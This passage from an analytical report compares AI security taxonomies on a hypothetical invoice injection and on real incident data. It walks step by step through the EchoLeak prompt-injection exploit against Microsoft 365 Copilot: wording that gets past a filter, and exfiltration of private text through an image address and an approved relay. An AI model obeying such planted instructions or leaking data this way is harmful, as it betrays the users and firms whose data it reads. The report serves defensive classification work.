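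The architecture dimension records which architectures a threat has been tested on, whereas the other dimensions describe the threat itself. If a family has only the single-agent label, the studies Baek and colleagues reviewed tested it only on single agents, which doesn't show that teams are immune. A new experiment could add a label without any change in the threat. ATLAS's evidence labels are similar, but they record how strong the evidence is, while Baek and colleagues record which architectures it comes from, and a defender would want to know both.

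The scheme covers agents, so it leaves out the summariser. Baek and colleagues excluded studies of standalone models unless the attack involved something specific to agents, such as tools or persistent memory. A company with both kinds of assistant would need a second scheme for the summariser and could not easily compare the two sets of records.

### The invoice message in every scheme

In the table below, the summariser produces a false summary, and the mail agent and the browser assistant send the bank correspondence to the stranger. The entries are one reasonable reading of each scheme.

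| Scheme | Summariser | Mail agent | Browser assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | Integrity violation by indirect prompt injection | Privacy compromise by indirect prompt injection; compromising connected resources | Same as the mail agent |
| MITRE ATLAS | Initial Access, Execution, Impact; Generative AI | Initial Access, Execution, Collection, Exfiltration; Agentic AI | Same as the mail agent |
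| OWASP, language model list | Prompt injection | Prompt injection; excessive agency if the agent did not need to send mail | Same, with a stronger case for excessive agency |
| OWASP, agentic list | Not covered | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse | Same as the mail agent |
| ASTRIDE | Tampering; "A" is doubtful because there is no agent | "A"; information disclosure; elevation of privilege | Same letters, larger diagram |
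| Cisco | Goal hijacking; harmful content | Goal hijacking; data privacy violation | Same, with the instruction in an image |
| Baek and colleagues | Not covered | Reasoning and action; agent–tool boundary; goal, action and trust integrity, confidentiality; single agent | Same, but agent–environment boundary |

The first move, from the summariser to the mail agent, changes something in every row, partly because the result changes from a false summary to a leak. If the summariser's display loads images and leaks a pasted email thread, the summariser's NIST entry also becomes a privacy compromise, and much of the difference disappears. The remaining differences are in labels that depend on having an agent, such as ATLAS's platform label and OWASP's second list.

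The second move, from the mail agent to the browser assistant, changes very little, although it puts the company's bank account within reach. The clearest change is in the scheme by Baek and colleagues. The mail agent receives the message as the result of a tool call, and they assign all tool results to the agent–tool boundary, whatever their source. The browser assistant sees the message on a screen, and they treat manipulated interface elements as part of the agent's environment. The boundary label therefore depends on the interface, one of the five properties of a deployment setting. The correct label would be less clear for a browser tool that also requests the page's code through a function.

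If the sender changes the instruction so that the browser assistant makes a payment, more of the schemes classify the attack differently. The NIST entry becomes an integrity violation, because no private information has to leak. ATLAS would need Impact, and perhaps Lateral Movement for the step from webmail to the bank, though MITRE defines that tactic as moving through the victim's AI environment, and a bank's website is not really part of that. The labels change because of what the attacker did with the assistant's authority, but none of them records how much authority was available. An assistant that could have emptied the account therefore gets the same entry as one with a $50 limit.

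Excessive agency is a partial exception, since it applies only to systems with more power than they need. But a system can be dangerous even when it has only the power it needs. For example, an assistant whose main job is paying suppliers needs access to the bank, so it may have no excessive agency and still be the company's most dangerous system.

The taxonomies also barely cover human checks. OWASP's entry for trust exploitation and the families for trust and oversight in Baek and colleagues' scheme cover attacks on the person who is supposed to check, but not whether there was such a person. If the mail agent shows the employee each draft and the employee approves the stolen correspondence without reading it, the table's entries stay the same unless an analyst decides that the attacker exploited the employee's trust.

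Most of the rows also don't show the order of events. If the mail agent saves the hidden instruction in its notes on Monday and leaks an invoice on Thursday, an analyst can record both the poisoned memory and the leak in several schemes. ATLAS comes closest to showing a sequence because its tactics correspond to steps, but attackers can repeat steps or take them in a different order. In every scheme, the analyst has to add dates or a numbered list of events to show that Monday's note caused Thursday's leak.

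The attack in which a page changes just before the click is harder to classify than the invoice message, especially in a taxonomy made up mainly of ways to mislead a model, because it contains no instruction and the model reads the screen correctly. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. This attack exploits the delay between reading the screen and clicking, so it may be out of scope. Baek and colleagues could call it environmental manipulation, but the attack surfaces for that family are the agent's goal, state and reasoning, which all worked properly. The attack fits most easily into STRIDE, as spoofing, since a dangerous button takes the place of a harmless one.

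OWASP's 2026 list includes mappings to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list. These help a company find related advice, but it can't use them to convert records from one taxonomy to another without losing information. OWASP's "prompt injection" entry covers both direct and indirect injection, while NIST lists the two separately, each under several attacker goals. A company that recorded only the OWASP entry could not work out the NIST entry, because the OWASP entry doesn't specify who wrote the instruction or what the attacker wanted.

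## Whether the classifications work on real incidents

The invoice message is a made-up example, so none of its facts are in doubt. Real incidents are a harder test for a taxonomy, because investigators may know only part of what happened and whoever records the case chooses which part to describe.

### How EchoLeak worked

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, chats and files. The company Aim Security found the flaw, which became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public system for identifying flaws in particular products. An outsider could obtain a company's private data by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to open the message or click on anything.

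1. The attacker sends an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but this wording got past it.
2. The email waits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about a related topic. Copilot's software then retrieves it along with genuine documents. The attacker can improve the odds by covering many topics in the email.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts an image in its answer. The image's web address contains private text from the other documents.
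4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it misses one way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The page allows images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service fetches outside content on request, so it passes the private text to the attacker's server.

Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak attack, but no one is known to have used it for theft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

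### One flaw, several categories

The attack needed several weaknesses, and fixing any one of them would have stopped this version of it. Which weakness counts as *the* flaw depends on the point of view and the level of description, as it did for xterm.

| Point of view | The design as a whole | The component that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions and data share one stream (prompt injection) | The filter did not recognise the email's wording (inadequate input filtering) |
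| The application | A stranger's mail could direct software that had the employee's access (confused deputy) | Link removal missed a format, and an approved service relayed the request (improper output handling) |
| The data owner | A stranger could read company documents (information disclosure) | Private text left in an image's address (an unguarded outgoing channel) |

All six entries are correct, so the category changes in both directions. On OWASP's 2026 list, EchoLeak could count as prompt injection (ranked first), sensitive information disclosure (second) or improper output handling (tenth). Improper output handling fits especially well because, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the entry now explicitly covers displays that automatically fetch outside resources. This fault is among the easiest to repair, but a company working down the list would reach it last.

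The NIST index is more stable because it separates the attacker's goal from the technique. It classifies EchoLeak as a privacy compromise by indirect prompt injection from all three points of view. However, that entry doesn't show that the data got out through a flaw in Copilot's link removal, so it gives Microsoft's programmers little help.

Each point of view also leads to a different repair. The model's developer can train it to resist such emails, the application's developers can fix how it removes links, and a customer might keep outside mail out of Copilot's searches.

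Copilot's deployment setting is also debatable. In this attack, the software retrieved documents and the model returned text. The model called no tool to send anything, and the browser took the harmful step, so Copilot was working as a standalone application. With other features turned on, Copilot can carry out actions and would count as an agent.

The five properties of a deployment setting are more informative than either name. Anyone could supply input by email, and the message stayed in the mailbox until a search found it. The model could read whatever the employee could read, and the interface loaded images without anyone checking the answer first. A company that reserved its strict controls for agents would not have applied them to this product. The product met all three conditions in Willison's rule about dangerous combinations, so the rule would have flagged it.

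### OWASP's vote and its incident records

For its 2026 ranked list, OWASP compared its experts' vote with records of real incidents. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers built for the purpose identified 6,639 of them, or 86%, as detailed enough to sort. Invicti gives the same figures, while OWASP's announcement mentions only "thousands" of incidents.

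The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP wanted the data to move a risk up or down where it differed widely from the experts' vote, but did not want a single noisy year of data to override the experts. The vote and the incident data differed most on two risks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

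The three-to-one weighting does not by itself explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. So OWASP probably used more detailed data than ranks, such as shares of the vote, and prompt injection must then have had a large lead among the experts. Or judgement may have played a part. Invicti says prompt injection kept its place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low count, which would make the explanation part of the ranking.

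### Good defences or missing records?

OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it. A rival explanation is that the attacks succeed but the databases seldom record them as prompt injection. If each successful attack could produce one record, the number of records in a category would be

*R = A × s × d × r*,

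where *A* is the number of attempts, *s* the share that succeed, *d* the share of successes that somebody notices, and *r* the share of those that reach a database under the right category. OWASP's explanation is a small *s*, and the rival explanation is a small *d* or *r*.

The number of records in an incident database is not enough on its own to determine how many attacks were attempted, what share succeeded, or what share of the successful ones were recorded. If a million attempts succeed 0.01% of the time and half of the 100 successful attacks are recorded, the database has 50 records. It also has 50 if 10,000 attempts succeed 10% of the time and one in 20 of the 1,000 successful attacks is recorded.

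Vulnerability databases fit the formula badly because they record flaws in products rather than attacks. EchoLeak would have one CVE number regardless of how many criminals had used it, if any. If the invoice message fooled the small company's own mail agent, there would probably be no CVE, since the company would have no reason to publish a flaw in software that only it uses.

Some evidence supports OWASP's explanation. Newer models resist known injections much better than older ones, and limits on permissions can make a successful injection harmless. But people at OWASP have also been pessimistic about the defences. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster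 than models are learning to detect them.

Better evidence comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers read vulnerability records by hand. They started with 295 security advisories that mentioned terms related to language models and that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had published between January 2025 and January 2026. After removing software that had little to do with language models, two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 advisories using OWASP's 2025 list. They could give an advisory several labels.

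| Category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Prompt injection ranks third among these advisories, though with only 100 of them its true share could be between about 12% and 27%. It ranks below tenth in OWASP's data. This difference more likely comes from what each collection contains and how people or classifiers labelled it than from better defences, since the developers of this software presumably had much the same defences available as everyone in OWASP's data.

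Misinformation is near the top of OWASP's incident record but does not occur in the GitHub sample. A confident false answer is rarely a flaw in a software package, so most of OWASP's misinformation cases probably came from the database of AI harms. If so, a different mixture of databases would have produced a different ranking.

Prompt injection's rank could also depend heavily on whether OWASP's classifiers gave each case one label or several. Of the 18 advisories with prompt injection, 10 also had improper output handling and 10 had excessive agency. Seven had both, so 13 had at least one of the two. If each case could have only one label, and these 13 went to the other categories, prompt injection would fall from 18 cases to 5.

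The original records make this kind of mistake easy. GitHub's advisories have fields for severity, affected versions and CWE entries, but none for whether a language model was involved. Shifat and colleagues had to check 133 software packages one by one to find out, and 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages unrelated to language models. The advisory for the spacy-llm package is correctly filed as code injection, but that label doesn't show that an attacker could inject code through prompt templates and text the model had generated.

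OWASP's classifiers also set aside 1,075 incidents, 14% of the total, for lack of detail. That is enough to change the ranking if many of them were prompt injections. It is quite possible that many were, because recognising an injection requires knowing what was in the model's input, which a short record is likely to leave out.

The rival explanation therefore has more direct evidence, although both may be true. Attacks can also still appear in a database when strong defences against them exist. SQL injection has a reliable fix but still appeared 11 times in the 295 advisories. Testing OWASP's explanation properly would require companies' own logs, to see whether those with weaker defences suffer more successful injections.

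### What counts as an incident

Public collections also differ in what they count. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a dataset with labels from OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS, includes real attacks, published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and testers' findings. EchoLeak would fit three of these four categories even with no victims. The dataset also has an entry for each probe in a popular scanning tool, although a probe is a test that someone could run, not something that happened.

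According to an announcement, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* contained 7,725 entries, each graded as curated, reviewed or automatic. OWASP's collection is close in size, with 7,714 entries, but no published source links the two.

The dataset's method for removing duplicates creates another problem. When two entries describe the same case, the software keeps both sets of labels and the higher severity rating. This makes sense if each source noticed something the other missed. But well-known cases have more sources, so they will tend to get more labels and higher severity ratings than obscure ones, even if the attacks were identical.

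### What researchers have tested

Published experiments avoid some of these gaps because the researchers know exactly what they did. Baek and colleagues selected 22 of their 66 studies for close analysis. Each had to target an agent based on a language model, try at least one concrete attack, describe it in enough detail and release something that others could inspect. Some of the other 44 may also have released material but failed another condition, so the total that released material could be higher than 22.

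Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents, and six tested several agents together. Most tested prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory or attacks through tools, while fewer tested attacks on human oversight or attacks that last across sessions. Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten of them belong to the same studies, so they add little independent evidence.

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's vote and is among the most tested attacks, but it falls outside the top ten in OWASP's incident data. These findings do not contradict each other. A researcher can easily test prompt injection in a simulated mailbox, with software checking whether the attack worked. Testing whether a tired manager approves a harmful action requires real people and takes longer. The number of studies on a threat may therefore not reflect how common it is outside the laboratory.

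Experiments can estimate *s* in the formula above for the attacks researchers chose, but they do not measure how many criminals try these attacks or how many victims notice.

Even the success rates are hard to combine, because the studies define success differently. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker achieved their goal in the simulated environment. AiTM, in which the attacker alters messages between agents, checks whether answers to multiple-choice questions changed as the attacker wanted. MAMA measures how much invented personal data an attacker could recover.

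AiTM and MAMA both tested agents arranged in a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next. Chains were especially vulnerable to AiTM's attacks but leaked relatively little in MAMA. These results would look contradictory in a taxonomy that recorded only the architecture. A taxonomy that also recorded the security property would show that AiTM concerns integrity and MAMA concerns confidentiality, though the attackers in the two studies also had different powers.

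### Do two people choose the same labels?

Shifat and colleagues measured how well their two annotators agreed before the two discussed any differences. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the annotators agree and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Their kappa was 0.76. A second measure, Gwet's AC1, gave 0.95.

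Kappa and AC1 differ here because most labels do not apply to most advisories. Two people who both rarely choose "data and model poisoning" will agree about it nearly all the time, even if they never choose it for the same case. Kappa counts much of this agreement as chance, more than AC1 does. The kappa of 0.76 is therefore the more cautious guide to how reliably people can find the cases that belong in a rare category.

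Neither figure shows how often the annotators chose exactly the same labels for an advisory, but a rough estimate is possible. Labeling 100 advisories with ten categories takes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the final data contain 136 labels. If the annotators used labels about this often, and if the kappa covers all 1,000 decisions together, they agreed on about 94% of the decisions. If their disagreements were independent, they would match on all ten categories for about 56% of advisories. The real share may be higher because disagreements probably cluster in the difficult cases.

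This is a good result for a list with so many overlaps, but the conditions favoured agreement. The annotators were among the study's authors, worked from a detailed guideline and read technical descriptions. Two companies classifying their own incidents separately would probably agree less often. High agreement also doesn't mean the labels are right, since two people who always took the data owner's point of view would agree about EchoLeak and both miss the faulty link removal.

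The result applies only to OWASP's 2025 list. Complete matches would probably be rarer with Baek and colleagues' scheme, which has 29 labels. OWASP's ranking also depends on its automatic classifiers, so it would be just as important to know how often those classifiers match human experts.

### The six criteria

The AI schemes fall short on all six of Howard and Longstaff's criteria to some extent. Whether this matters depends on what people use the schemes for.

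| Criterion | Main shortcoming | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | EchoLeak fits three OWASP entries, and 37 of the 100 advisories had several labels | When someone ranks categories or adds them up |
| Exhaustive | Some advisories fit none of OWASP's ten entries, and NIST's 2025 scheme excludes the Hugging Face break-in | When cases without a category disappear from the record |
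| Unambiguous | Definitions leave the point of view and the level open | When the category decides who has to repair the flaw |
| Repeatable | The measured agreement covers one list and two well-prepared people | When organisations combine their data |
| Accepted | Several schemes compete, and new editions change their entries | When someone compares different years |
| Useful | Most schemes omit the system's authority, human checks and the order of events | When a company chooses controls for a particular system |

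Overlap between categories does little harm in planning, as with STRIDE. A team that considers EchoLeak under three headings may find three fixes. Overlap can distort statistics, but publishing which labels occur together limits the harm. Shifat and colleagues did this, so readers can see how much lower the figure for prompt injection would be under a different counting rule.

Gaps likewise matter more in a database than in a top ten. The published label counts show that the gap in OWASP's list is not negligible. Of the 100 advisories, 63 had one label and 37 had at least two, including 7 with at least three, for a total of at least 144 labels. The ten OWASP categories account for only 136, so at least 8 advisories must have been labeled "miscellaneous", meaning they fit nothing on the list. An "other" category is enough to keep such cases in the record, provided someone rereads them before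 the next edition.

Ambiguity does more damage because readers can't see it in the finished data. If one analyst files EchoLeak under prompt injection and another files a similar flaw under information disclosure, the totals look precise and nobody can tell that the analysts used different rules. A written rule would help, such as one requiring analysts to record the way in, the failed component and the loss separately. Each field would then describe one aspect of the incident, and analysts would no longer have to decide which is the real flaw.

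OWASP's list is well accepted, with more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP. But its categories can change between editions. "System prompt leakage" has become "hidden context exposure", which Invicti says also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. A rise in incidents in this category between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come entirely from the new definition. OWASP's new appendix maps the list to specific versions of nine other frameworks, so analysts can see which definitions they are comparing.

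The schemes are more useful together than alone. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models, and 8 of the 20 advisories labelled excessive agency were also classified in CWE as ordinary command injections. A programmer can use the CWE entry to find which line of code to repair. The OWASP label indicates that a model with too much authority could reach that line, so the company should also check what else the model can reach. Someone currently has to work out the OWASP label by hand for every advisory, because the database has no field for it.
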